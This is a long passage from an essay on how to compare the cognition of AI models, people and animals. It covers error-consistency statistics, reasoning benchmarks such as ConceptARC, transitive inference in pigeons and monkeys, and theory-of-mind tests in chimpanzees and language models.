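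Two systems agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so we expect them to agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 90% of items, κ is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A κ of 0 means the systems agree no more often than chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same items.

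Geirhos and colleagues compared people with neural networks that recognise images. The networks tended to make errors on the same images as one another, even when their designs differed, and people tended to make errors on the same images as other people. The overlap between the networks' errors and people's errors was only slightly above chance. This was good evidence that those networks did not recognise images the way people do, but we can infer little from it about the much more capable models of 2026.

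High consistency is harder to interpret, because some items are hard for almost any procedure. Suppose that 15 out of 100 images are too blurred for anyone to recognise. Two systems each get 80 of the other 85 right, and their errors on those 85 are unrelated. They will still agree on about 91 of the 100 images on average, giving a κ of about 0.71. This is slightly higher than in the example above, entirely because of the blurred images. Wrong labels in the answer key would have the same effect. One remedy is to compare systems only on items of similar difficulty, but even then the systems might have picked up the same bias from similar training data.

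The measure also ignores which wrong answer a system gives. If one system calls a cat a dog and another calls it a teapot, they count as agreeing. Two systems with different accuracies also cannot reach a κ of 1. With accuracies of 80% and 95%, they can agree on at most 85% of items, and 77% agreement is expected by chance, so κ cannot exceed about 0.35. A low value may therefore just mean that one system is better at the task.

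### Right answers with unintended rules

Mitchell's group looked for differences behind the correct answers by asking for the rules of their coloured-grid puzzles, and found that models stated the intended rule less often than people did. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, give the detailed results. The puzzles come from ConceptARC, a set of 480 tasks built around 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside. The models received each grid either as an array of numbers that stood for colours or as an image. With a medium amount of reasoning and access to Python, they did as follows:

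| Model | Right grid, from numbers | Share of those with an unintended or wrong rule | Right grid, from images | Intended rule, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People, who saw images, got 73% of the grids right. About 7% of their correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule.

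In one task, the solver has to output the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer. A signature test would recolour the grid so that the middle colour no longer has the second-smallest number. If Claude used its stated rule, it should then give a specific wrong answer that we can predict. Such a test would help address the worry that a model may produce its answer one way and then make up a rule to fit it.

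The true gap between people (7%) and o3 (27%) could be considerably smaller, because roughly 19% of people's correct answers came with no rule or one too unclear to classify. If all of those answers had relied on unintended rules, the figure for people would be about 26%. That seems unlikely, and people's rules did mention objects and shapes much more often than the models' rules, which tended to mention cells, rows and values.

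Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether newer models could use a rule in several ways. They took 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the older and generally harder set on which ConceptARC is modelled. For each puzzle, the model had to do five things besides solving it:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
- invent a pair that does
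- repair a pair that does not
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

Five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, produced the right grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles, but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58%. Kimi K2.5 solved fewer puzzles than MiniMax M2.5 (63% against 73%) but passed all five tests on nearly twice as many. On 50 new handmade puzzles, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

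Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model that passes each of five unrelated tests 85% of the time will pass all five only 44% of the time. To check whether variety exposed failures, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had once passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tests, compared with 20.2% of trials with one type of test repeated five times. Without the test of inventing a pair, however, the rates were nearly equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%. GPT-5.4 was also inconsistent from run to run. It passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups.

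Beger and colleagues also report that models contradict rules that they have correctly written as programs. When a model's program was right but its answer to another test was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time, compared with 99% when both were right. A low figure was almost inevitable, because a wrong answer has to disagree with a fully correct program. The 21% presumably comes from programs that passed the checks but were wrong elsewhere. Each test also began in a fresh conversation, so the model answered without access to its program and may have inferred a different rule the second time.

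The results are good evidence that these models' grasp of a rule was unreliable, but weaker evidence that the models differ from people. The team did not run a formal study of people, and many people who understand a puzzle could not write a Python program for it.

### Matching people's judgements

*CogGym*, a larger comparison published in September 2026, converts 258 experiments from 100 psychology papers into a common format and gives them to 50 models. Many of the experiments involve judgements such as how much someone is to blame for an accident. It tests whether a model's answers rise and fall from item to item as people's do, including where people are biased or unsure, rather than whether the answers are correct.

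For each experiment, the team ran a model ten times on every item and calculated R², the squared correlation between the model's average answers and people's. To find out how high R² could reasonably go, they repeatedly split the human participants into two random halves and compared the halves' answers, correcting for the smaller samples.

| Material | Best model's R² | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
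| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The ceiling compares one group's averages with another's. A single person's answers would usually match the group average less closely, so a model at 0.59 might be nearer to a typical person than the table suggests. Still, the gap is too large for noisy data to explain. When 521 new participants repeated 15 of the experiments, their averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.62 on the same experiments.

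The team also considered whether the models differ from people because they reason better. Only 11 experiments reported accuracy, and on those people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Contamination, meaning exposure to the studies during training, does not seem to have helped much. Gemini could name the source paper for 29 of 175 experiments, but its fit was not significantly better on experiments where its guess was closer to the right title.

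Larger models fitted people better, but R² is too coarse to show whether they also work more like people internally. Most of these experiments compare conditions that should differ if a particular theory is right, and a model could get a respectable R² while missing exactly that difference. *CogGym* also leaves out response times, which psychologists have used to distinguish procedures that give the same answers. Its most useful contribution may be the common format, which would let researchers check whether models show the effect each experiment was designed to find.

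### When the test causes the failure

Models tested on ConceptARC sometimes solved puzzles with unintended rules, but when the puzzles were shown as images, all three models stated the intended rule for more puzzles than they solved. They often misjudged the size of the grid, which has little to do with abstract reasoning. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2026) attributes about 80% of the failures of models that take images on this type of puzzle to errors in perception. That figure comes from reading the models' written reasoning, which may not reveal every cause, but it agrees with the ConceptARC results. A low score can therefore understate competence, because it also depends on the other abilities the test requires.

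Jean Piaget noticed that infants under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they lack object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* notes that they may instead forget to search or be unable to coordinate the movements needed to get the toy.

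In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman gave five-month-old infants a test that required only looking. The infants watched a screen swing up and over like a drawbridge. The experimenters then put a box in its path. Sometimes the screen stopped when it reached the hidden box, and sometimes it swung all the way over, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the full swing, which suggests that they expected the box to be in the way.

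Removing the need to reach allowed another explanation of the result. The infants had watched the full swing repeatedly before the box appeared, and critics later argued that they may have looked longer because they still liked that familiar movement. Making a test easier often makes its results harder to interpret in this way. An infant's search under a cloth is hard to explain unless the infant expects to find something there, but an infant might look at a screen for many reasons.

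### Smelling instead of looking

Dogs' failure on the mirror test is similarly hard to interpret. In the test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970, an experimenter secretly marks an animal in a spot it can see only in a mirror. Chimpanzees used the mirror to find and touch the mark, which suggests that they recognised themselves. Dogs do not pass, but they rely heavily on smell and may not care about a mark on their fur.

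Alexandra Horowitz designed an olfactory version, published in 2017 as *Smelling themselves*. Dogs could sniff canisters that held their own urine, their own urine with another smell added, or other dogs' urine. They spent longer on their own urine when it had the added smell than when it did not, and longer on other dogs' urine than on their own. In a second experiment, they spent longer on the altered urine than on the added smell by itself, so the added smell alone does not explain their interest.

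Gallup and James Anderson objected in 2018 that telling one's own smell from others is not self-recognition, which seems right. A dog could treat its own smell as the most familiar one around and take an interest when it changes, without connecting the smell with itself. A useful control would be to add the same smell to the urine of a dog it lives with. If that attracted just as much extra attention, the dog's interest would be a response to changes in familiar smells generally.

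The olfactory test also doesn't require a dog to learn about its own body, which is the most important part of the mirror test. A chimpanzee that touches its own forehead has used its reflection to do this. A dog might do the equivalent by sniffing the altered urine and then checking its own body for the new smell. Horowitz's test suits dogs' senses much better than a mirror does, and her results show that dogs can tell the altered smell from the normal one. But the results don't show that dogs have the same ability as chimpanzees that pass the mirror test.

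### Task demands and the software around a model

Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank raised the same worry about language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024). Among other abilities, they tested whether models could judge grammar. An experimenter can ask a model whether "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is grammatical, or can compare the probabilities the model assigns to that sentence and to the same sentence with "are". Small models often did well by the second method and badly by the first. The gap was generally larger for models with fewer parameters or less training.

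The probabilities are good evidence that the models had picked up the relevant regularities of English. Whether they had "competence" at judging grammar depends on what we count as part of that ability. Many people speak correctly but are poor at explaining what is wrong with a sentence, and we would probably say that they know grammar but can't teach it. The models were small even for their time, so the study's main value now is its method of comparing two tests that differ mostly in the other skills they require.

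Today's models usually work inside a harness, the software that passes them observations, carries out their actions and manages what they remember. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) gave models text versions of nine classic rodent experiments. One small model's average success rate ranged from 20% to 57% depending only on settings such as how many past moves it could see and how many moves it had to choose at once. Each configuration had only 15 trials per task, so the figures are rough, but Bugaud is right to attribute the scores to the model and its interface together.

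The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 86.7%, compared with roughly 78.9% for rodents, but this does not mean that it navigates better than a mouse. In the water maze, a mouse has to learn where a platform lies under the surface. In Bugaud's version, a symbol on the text map marks the platform, and a simple program that heads for any visible goal reaches it every time.

Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of puzzle games with a standard harness used for every company's models. It then solves nearly all of them with a harness its developer designed to manage the model's context, the text it can draw on at a given moment.

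The 60% score may understate how well the model can reason about the games, because the standard harness may have made it lose track of things it had already worked out, as an infant might forget a hidden toy. But the developer's harness may also have handled part of the task for the model. Running other companies' models with equally good context management would help show how much of the gain is specific to this model. The lower score is the better guide for comparing models under the same conditions, while the higher one is better for predicting what people can do with the whole system.

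### Fair comparisons

Chaz Firestone, a cognitive scientist who studies vision, set out three conditions for comparing people and machines fairly in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020).

1. Limit machines like people. A person's eyes blur the tiny changes to a picture that can fool an image-recognition network, while the network receives the exact value of every pixel. Researchers could blur the network's input to match human eyesight before concluding that the two recognise objects differently.
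2. Limit people like machines. In ConceptARC, people saw colours while the models could see numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has given people the numbers. If people then started sorting colours by number too, much of the gap in unintended rules would come from the input rather than the procedure.
3. Where the same test can't suit both, give each a different one that suits it. Horowitz's smell test follows this advice, and the argument over it shows how hard it is to keep the two tests about the same ability.

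These conditions make it easier to defend any subject that does badly. The psychologist Euan Macphail took this defence furthest in the 1980s. He proposed that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, because contextual variables, such as how well the apparatus suits a species or how much the animal wants the reward, could account for every difference in performance. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, reject his conclusion but accept that it is often impossible to tell why an animal failed. The same test may suit some species better than others, but adapting it to each species makes the results harder to compare.

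Bastos and Taylor argue that if contextual variables explained all the differences in species' performance, distantly related species should differ the most, because it is harder to design one test that suits them all. But great apes, parrots and crows can all work out where a reward went after someone moved it inside a container, while many other mammals and birds fail. The argument is reasonable, but evolutionary distance may be a poor guide to which tests suit which animals. Apes, parrots and crows are all good at handling objects, so one test may suit them all. When dogs did badly with hidden containers, the container itself turned out to distract them.

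An excuse for a failure should predict something we can check. Apes did badly at getting food out of a tube with a trap in it when they had to push the food away from themselves with a tool. If the pushing was the problem, apes allowed to pull the food towards themselves should do better. They learned much faster, and they also passed a control in which the tube was upside down and the trap no longer mattered. Similarly, if chimpanzees failed some cooperative tests because they had to cooperate, they should do better on competitive tests, which they passed.

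Researchers who keep changing a test until the subject passes run a different risk, which is that the subject passes by luck. If a subject without the ability has a 10% chance of passing each version, it has a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten. Researchers therefore need to repeat a success on the tenth version with new subjects or new items. If the subject still fails after the suspected obstacle is removed, that obstacle becomes a much weaker explanation for the failure, and anyone who still wants to argue that the subject has the ability has to propose another obstacle and test that too.

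## Testing rival explanations: ranking and mindreading

Comparative psychologists have long disputed whether animals can rank things and whether chimpanzees know what others see. In both disputes, the rival explanations at first made nearly all the same predictions, so researchers had to invent a situation in which the predictions would differ.

### Choosing B over D

If Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, then Anna is taller than Carl. Psychologists call this step transitive inference. To test it in animals, they use pairs of pictures. The animal practises each pair many times and gets food for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. It then sees B and D together for the first time. An animal that has put the five pictures in order should choose B.

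A series of three pictures is too short to test for inference. Allen (2006) describes how pigeons and rats trained to choose A over B and B over C usually choose A over C. They can do this without inference, because A has always earned food and C never has. A series of five pictures avoids this problem when the animals choose between B and D, because each has been the right choice in one pair and the wrong choice in another.

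In *Transitive Inference Formation in Pigeons*, von Fersen, Wynne and colleagues (1991) trained six pigeons to peck at white shapes on a black background. Four learned the pairs after 125 sessions, and they chose B over D in 87.5% of tests. Squirrel monkeys, chimpanzees and four-year-old children had already passed similar tests, and most theories held that they did so using some mental representation of the order.

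Von Fersen and colleagues proposed a simpler mechanism, value transfer. Each picture has a direct value, which depends on how often choosing it earns food. It also picks up a share of the value of the picture that beats it:

total value = direct value + a × total value of the picture that beats it

Suppose the share, a, is 0.2, and the direct values are 1 for A (which always wins), 0 for E (which always loses) and 0.5 for the rest.

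| Picture | Direct value | Transferred value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | none | 1.000 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 × 1.000 | 0.700 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.700 | 0.640 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.640 | 0.628 |
| E | 0 | 0.2 × 0.628 | 0.126 |

B ends up with a value of 0.70 and D with about 0.63, because B appeared alongside A, which always wins, while D appeared alongside C, which wins only half the time. A pigeon that simply prefers the picture with the higher value will choose B.

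The five totals measure how rewarding each picture has been. They fall in the right order, so someone could call them a ranking, but an experimenter can change how rewarding a picture has been without changing which picture beats which.

A mental ranking and value transfer also both explain some finer details. Animals and people usually do better when the two pictures are further apart in the series, and they do better on pairs at either end than on pairs in the middle. Value transfer fits this pattern because, in the table, B and D differ in value by more than C and D do, and the biggest gaps are at the ends. If an animal has a mental ranking but is a little unsure of each picture's position, it will also confuse neighbours most often and may be surest of the two ends.

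Von Fersen and colleagues next added a picture at each end of the series, X above A and F below E. D over E had been the easiest pair for the pigeons, and it now became the hardest, as value transfer predicts. This is partly unsurprising, since most theories predict that a pair gets harder once it is no longer at the end. More tellingly, the pigeons also did worse on D over E than on A over B, the matching pair near the other end. A ranking built inwards from both ends should make those two pairs equally hard.

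They then closed the series into a loop by rewarding F over X. Value transfer predicts that all seven values become equal. One pigeon stopped responding and another could no longer tell the training pairs apart. The other two relearned the pairs but chose at random when shown new pairs. Their random choices are only weak evidence against ranking, because a loop has no correct ranking either. These two birds must also have used some method other than value transfer to relearn the pairs, because equal values would give them no basis for choosing. They may have memorised the answer to each pair.

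### Setting rewards against rank

Rewards could lead a pigeon to prefer B to D even if no value passed between pictures. A pigeon soon learns to avoid B when A is there, because choosing A always brings a reward, so it makes few unrewarded choices of B. It will probably take longer to learn to avoid D when C is there, because choosing C brings a reward only half the time. It would therefore make more unrewarded choices of D than of B.

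An experimenter can reverse D's bad record by giving the pigeon many extra trials with D and E, since choosing D is right in all of them. If nine in ten of D's appearances are now with E, D's direct value rises to 0.9 and its total to about 1.03, well above B's 0.70. A pigeon that follows value should then switch to D, while one that follows a ranking should still choose B.

Lazareva and Wasserman (2012), in *Transitive inference in pigeons*, ran this test, and their pigeons still preferred B. They also measured how strongly the birds associated B and D with food, but none of the measures tracked the birds' choices between the two, before or after the extra training. Camarena, García-Leal and colleagues (2018), in *Transitive Inference Remains Despite Overtraining on Premise Pair C+D-*, gave pigeons extra trials with C and D instead, and the birds still chose B over D. This is weaker evidence,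 because D was never rewarded in those extra trials.

Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017), in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, gave the extra trials first. They showed monkeys and people only the last two pictures of a seven-picture list, F and G, and then taught them the whole list. The monkeys learned to expect that a new picture would be the correct choice over F, however often choosing F had been rewarded. People were briefly biased towards F. On this test, people's choices followed past rewards more than the monkeys' did, probably because the monkeys had practised on many lists and the people were new to the task.

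*Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys* (Jensen, Alkan and colleagues, 2019) reports a later experiment by the same team, in which four macaques learned lists of seven photographs on a tablet computer. Throughout training and testing, correct choices of lower-ranked photos brought larger rewards: one drop of water for A, two for B, and so on up to six for F. The reward for choosing each photo, averaged over the training pairs it appeared in, was 1 drop for A, 1 for B, 1.5 for C, 2 for D, 2.5 for E, 3 for F and nothing for G. A monkey that always chose the photo with the higher average would get four of the six training pairs wrong.

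To check that learning from rewards alone could not solve this task, Jensen and colleagues simulated learners that estimate how much reward each photo brings and tend to choose the better one. With any settings, the simulated learners never got more than 60% of choices right, even after almost 2,000 trials with every possible pair. The monkeys did better. But rewards did influence them, since they learned faster and made fewer mistakes when the team reversed the reward sizes so that A brought the largest reward.

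The simulated learners stored one value per photo. A learner that stored a separate value for each photo in each pair could master the training pairs, much as the pigeons in the loop may have done. It could also learn the other pairs during testing, because the monkeys still got water for correct answers and saw each pair about 28 times in a full session. But it would have to guess the first time it saw a new pair, so success on those first trials would be the best evidence that the monkeys didn't learn this way. With the rewards set against rank, the monkeys' first choices were close to chance.

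There were very few first trials, but Jensen and colleagues' estimates from the later trials suggested that the monkeys began above chance. The monkeys also did better on photos that were further apart in the list, which separate memories for each pair would not explain. These results make a memorised list of pairs unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence against it than against the single-value learner.

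There is strong evidence that simple reward learning does not explain transitive inference in monkeys, and fairly good evidence that it does not fully explain it in pigeons. There is less evidence that the animals rank the items. Jensen and colleagues think that a ranking and a reward system work in parallel, but they accept that other mechanisms could produce the same choices.

The right explanation may also differ between animals. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training* (2025) supports the reward explanation for bees. Lazareva's laboratory reports on Drake University's *relational learning* page that damage to the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, impaired the choice of B only in pigeons that had not been relying on reward values. Averaging results across pigeons could therefore hide two different mechanisms.

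### Transitive inference in language models

In *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (2025), Rane and colleagues apply their principles to a case study of transitive inference to show that methods from animal research can give a fuller picture of an LLM's reasoning than a single score can.

The test changes when the subject is an LLM, because the prompt can state "B beats C" and the model doesn't have to learn it from hundreds of rewards. Value transfer in its original form is then no longer a serious rival explanation, but other shortcuts are. If the items are a whale, a horse and a mouse, the model may already have learned their sizes in training. If the statements come in order, B appears before D, and a model that picks whichever item appears first will be right. Experimenters can address these problems by using invented names and shuffling the statements.

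An experimenter could also adapt the pigeons' extra trials by repeating "D beats E" 20 times in the prompt and stating each of the other facts once. A model that has worked out the order should still answer that B beats D, whereas one influenced by how often each name appears as a winner should lean towards D. Models that write out their reasoning can put the whole list in order before they answer, so a test of this shortcut should also ask for an immediate answer.

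### What another chimpanzee can see

Mindreading means predicting what others will do by representing what they see, know or believe. Its rival, behaviour reading, uses only observable cues. David Premack and Guy Woodruff started the dispute over chimpanzees in 1978 with their paper *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videos of a person with a problem, such as bananas out of reach or a locked cage, and let her choose between photographs. She usually chose the one that showed a solution, such as a stick or a key.

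Premack and Woodruff suggested that Sarah understood what the person was trying to do. But Sarah had lived with people for years and might just have associated keys with locks. Her choices also didn't require her to know what anyone else could see.

Brian Hare and colleagues (2000) devised a more natural test in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*. They put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee in rooms on opposite sides of a third room that contained two pieces of food. Both animals could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other piece from the dominant chimpanzee. A subordinate chimpanzee normally leaves food to a dominant one, so it should go for the hidden piece if it knows what its rival can see.

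Subordinates preferred the hidden piece. In some trials they got a short head start, so they had to choose before they could see where the dominant was going. When the researchers replaced the barrier with a transparent one, the preference disappeared, so the chimpanzees were not just attracted to food beside a barrier. In 2002, Povinelli and a colleague failed to reproduce the main result. Another team reproduced it in 2007 and attributed the earlier failure to the layout of that experiment.

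Daniel Povinelli's more fundamental objection applied even if the result was sound. In *Chimpanzee minds: suspiciously human?* (2003), he and Jennifer Vonk argued that a chimpanzee cannot observe seeing directly. It has to work out what a rival sees from something observable, such as whether the rival is facing the food with nothing in between. The two hypotheses are then:

- Mindreading: clear line to the food → the rival sees the food → the rival will go for it
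- Behaviour reading: clear line to the food → the rival will go for it

Removing the middle step doesn't change the predictions. A chimpanzee could learn the shorter rule from years of watching dominant animals take food. A transparent barrier leaves the line to the food clear, so the shorter rule explains that result too. The same problem arises for any cue researchers might use to show a chimpanzee what another sees.

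### The reply from unification

Michael Tomasello and Josep Call replied that one experiment might have such an explanation but that the full set was harder to explain that way. By the time Call and Tomasello wrote *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind? 30 years later* (2008), chimpanzees had passed many different tests. In one, chimpanzees stole food from a human competitor by reaching through an opaque tunnel rather than a clear one. They also chose a silent door over a noisy one. A rule about clear lines to the food doesn't cover noise, so a behaviour reader needs another rule for it. Call and Tomasello thought it more plausible that chimpanzees understand what others perceive and know than that they had learned a separate rule for every test.

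The psychologist Andrew Whiten had made a similar argument by counting the links a mind would need. Suppose that a chimpanzee uses five cues to what others see, and that each cue affects the same five actions, such as stealing, hiding and begging. If it connects every cue directly to every action, it needs 5 × 5 = 25 links. If the cues all feed into one inner state, "the other sees it", which then affects the actions, it needs only 5 + 5 = 10. With the inner state, a new cue needs one more link instead of five.

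This is a good argument for some shared inner state, but a weaker one that the state represents seeing. A chimpanzee could save just as many links with a general category of behaviour, such as "oriented towards the food". But it would have to learn that many otherwise different cues belong to that category, and by then the category might be hard to distinguish from a simple idea of seeing.

Supporters of behaviour reading have to give reasons for preferring it, just as supporters of mindreading do. Researchers often call behaviour reading the "null hypothesis", as if they had to reject it before considering anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a statistical null hypothesis gets this status from the design of an experiment, and that a rival theory of the mind does not. One possible reason for preferring behaviour reading is Morgan's Canon, which favours "lower"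 mental faculties.

### See-through barriers

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist sceptical of the early evidence, proposed in 1998 to test mindreading using the chimpanzees' own experience, and Povinelli supported a similar test. Some animals first learn from being behind an unfamiliar barrier that they can see through it up close, and others learn that they cannot. From a distance, the barrier looks the same to both groups. The animals then watch somebody else go behind it.

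Both groups see the same person, barrier and line to the food. Neither has watched anyone use the barrier before, so neither could have learned how people behave behind it. A mindreader can use its own experience with the barrier to infer whether the person can see through it. A behaviour reader that relies on what it has learned from watching others should make the same prediction whichever barrier it tried. The experiment avoids the objection because the groups differ in what they have experienced, not in any cue they can observe.

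Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2019) ran such a test in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test*. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans first experienced either a see-through or an opaque version of a barrier. They then all watched the same kind of film while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. In the film, a person saw an object go into one of two boxes and then went behind the barrier. While the person was there, someone in an ape costume took the object away.

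When the person returned to search, apes that knew the barrier as opaque tended to look towards the box where the person had last seen the object, as if they expected the person to act on a false belief. Apes that knew the barrier as see-through did not. Both groups watched the same events, so nothing on the screen can explain the difference. For example, a tendency to look where something had moved would have affected both groups equally.

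The result is some of the best evidence for mindreading in apes, though several doubts remain. The philosopher Robert Lurz had argued before the experiment that even this design leaves room for behaviour reading. An ape might learn whether the barrier blocks a line to things on the other side, then apply its old rule about clear lines. This version is more complicated than the original, since the ape has to use what it has seen to decide which lines are clear for someone else. That seems close to knowing what others can see, so part of the remaining disagreement may be about what to call the ability.

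A more practical worry is that looking towards a box in anticipation is only an indirect sign of what an ape expects, although it takes little effort, which helps if apes struggle to show what they know. Attempts to repeat similar looking tests with infants and adults have often failed. Chimpanzees also failed earlier experiments in which they had to choose food based on a competitor's false belief. They might understand false beliefs but fail to show it in their choices, or their looking might depend on something simpler. An independent team should repeat the barrier test, ideally measuring food choices as well as looks.

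Thomas Bugnyar and colleagues used a related design with ravens in 2016. The birds learned to look through a peephole into the next room. Later, while hiding food, they heard recordings of another raven from that room. They guarded their food as they would in front of a visible rival when the peephole was open, but not when it was closed. No other raven was in view, so the birds could not have been reading its gaze. They might still have learned to treat an open peephole and raven sounds together as a warning, although they had only used the hole to watch people.

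### Theory of mind in language models

Researchers first tested LLMs with stories about false beliefs. In a standard example, a person finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the reader has to say what the person thinks is inside. Michal Kosinski (2024) reported in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of such problems, about as many as six-year-olds solve.

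Tomer Ullman had already shown in 2023 that small changes to a test could easily make a model fail it. When the bag was made of transparent plastic, the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that the person would believe the label. The model was probably relying on how such stories usually end. Hare and colleagues had made the same change for their chimpanzees by replacing an opaque barrier with a transparent one, and the chimpanzees allowed for it. But the two tests were not equally hard, because the chimpanzees could see through the barrier themselves, while GPT-3.5 had to work out from the word "transparent" that the popcorn was visible.

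Both results come from models that are now several generations old. Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman argued in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) that many disputes persist because researchers have not settled whether they want models to match people's answers or the computations behind those answers. A model could get every story right by keeping track of what each character knows or by recognising the type of story.

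In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the computations behind mindreading. They had 67 people and four LLMs play the employee in a 150-round game against a program that played the employer. In each round, the employee works or shirks and the employer decides whether to inspect, with neither knowing the other's choice in advance. Shirking is the better choice when there is no inspection, but the program adapts to the employee's habits.

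The team then wrote down several ways of playing as procedures and fitted each to the players' choices:

- A reward learner repeats whatever has paid off and keeps no record of the employer.
- Fictitious play tracks how often the employer inspects and responds to that.
- Influence play also allows for how the employee's own choices change what the employer expects.
- A fourth strategy chooses at random at fixed rates and learns nothing.

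Some models played twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that made them predict the employer's move before choosing. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, played only with the ordinary prompt. The team also simulated the best-fitting procedure for each group to see whether it behaved like the real players. Each pair of percentages in the table gives the real figure, then the simulated one.

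| Player | Average payoff | Best-fitting procedure | Chose to work | Switched choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.545 | Influence play | 34%, 35% | 46%, 48% |
| GPT-5 | 0.533 | Influence play | 34%, 32% | 53%, 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.371 | Reward learner | 5%, 59% | 4%, 9% |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 0.556 | Influence play | 47%, 44% | 70%, 69% |
| DeepSeek | 0.359 | Reward learner | 1%, 66% | 0%, 7% |
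| DeepSeek, predicting first | 0.502 | Fictitious play | 40%, 34% | 39%, 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | 0.448 | Influence play | 23%, 26% | 22%, 29% |

DeepSeek's first row shows why the simulations matter, since the best of several explanations can still be a bad one. The reward learner fitted DeepSeek's choices better than the other candidates, yet a simulated reward learner worked in 66% of rounds and DeepSeek in only 1%. DeepSeek was shirking almost every time, so it would be wrong to say that it had learned by reward.

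The better-fitting procedures also need careful interpretation. When a model is prompted to predict its opponent, it is unsurprising that a procedure that includes an opponent fits its choices better. A good fit also doesn't mean that the model understood the employer. Gemini's choices fitted influence play, the most sophisticated procedure, but its stated predictions of the employer's moves were right less often than coin tosses would have been. GPT-5's result is the most interesting because its choices fitted influence play without any instruction to predict, though the simulation switched choices less often than GPT-5 did.

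### Playing against deeper opponents

Sohail and colleagues also used a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent's depth of reasoning varied. Suppose you have been playing a lot of rock. A simple opponent expects more rock and plays paper. An opponent that thinks one step further expects you to foresee the paper and play scissors, so it plays rock. To win, you have to think exactly one step further than your opponent.

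GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three levels of opponent. It did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. DeepSeek did much worse against sophisticated opponents. The team concluded that GPT-5 flexibly adapts its depth of reasoning. Estimates from their model of adaptive play fit this conclusion, placing GPT-5 one level above its opponent more often than at any other level.

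The adaptive model fitted GPT-5's raw choices as well as a rival model of layered reasoning did, but it lost to that rival after a penalty for complexity. The adaptive model was the best fit for people and for DeepSeek, the weakest player. So the best-fitting model did not track how well each player did, and GPT-5 may have beaten people by playing in a different way.

The word "adapts" also needs qualifying, because no single run of an LLM had to notice that its opponent had changed. Each person played all three opponents in turn, but each LLM run met only one opponent for 40 rounds, and the team combined three runs into one artificial participant. GPT-5 settled on different depths in different runs. It could also read a list of the last ten rounds and take as long as it liked, whereas people had three seconds and relied on memory.

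Povinelli would probably ask whether GPT-5 needed to represent the opponent's reasoning at all. The opponents were programs, and their moves may have contained patterns that a player could learn without considering why they occurred. None of the six models the team fitted describes a player that learns repeated sequences of moves. Adding one would be a useful next step, as would changing the opponent mid-game. After the change, a player that represents the opponent's depth of reasoning might adjust within a few rounds, while one that had learned a sequence would have to start learning again.

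### What a computational model adds

Labels such as "associative" and "cognitive" are too vague to settle these disputes. Value transfer, a record of past rewards, and separate values for each pair are all associative, but they predict different choices. To compare them, researchers have to write each explanation as a procedure that gives a probability for every choice. They can then compare how probable each procedure made the observed choices, with a penalty for procedures flexible enough to fit almost anything. Finally, they can run the best procedure to check that it behaves like the animal.

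For example, we can turn value transfer into probabilities with a common rule for choosing between two values:

P(B over D) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_B − V_D)))

Here V_B and V_D are the total values of B and D, and β measures how strongly value controls the choice. With the values in the earlier table, β has to be about 27 to produce the pigeons' 87.5% preference for B over D. The same β predicts 83% for B over C but only 58% for C over D. A pigeon with an evenly spaced but noisy ranking that also chose B over D 87.5% of the time would choose B over C, and C over D, about 72% of the time each.

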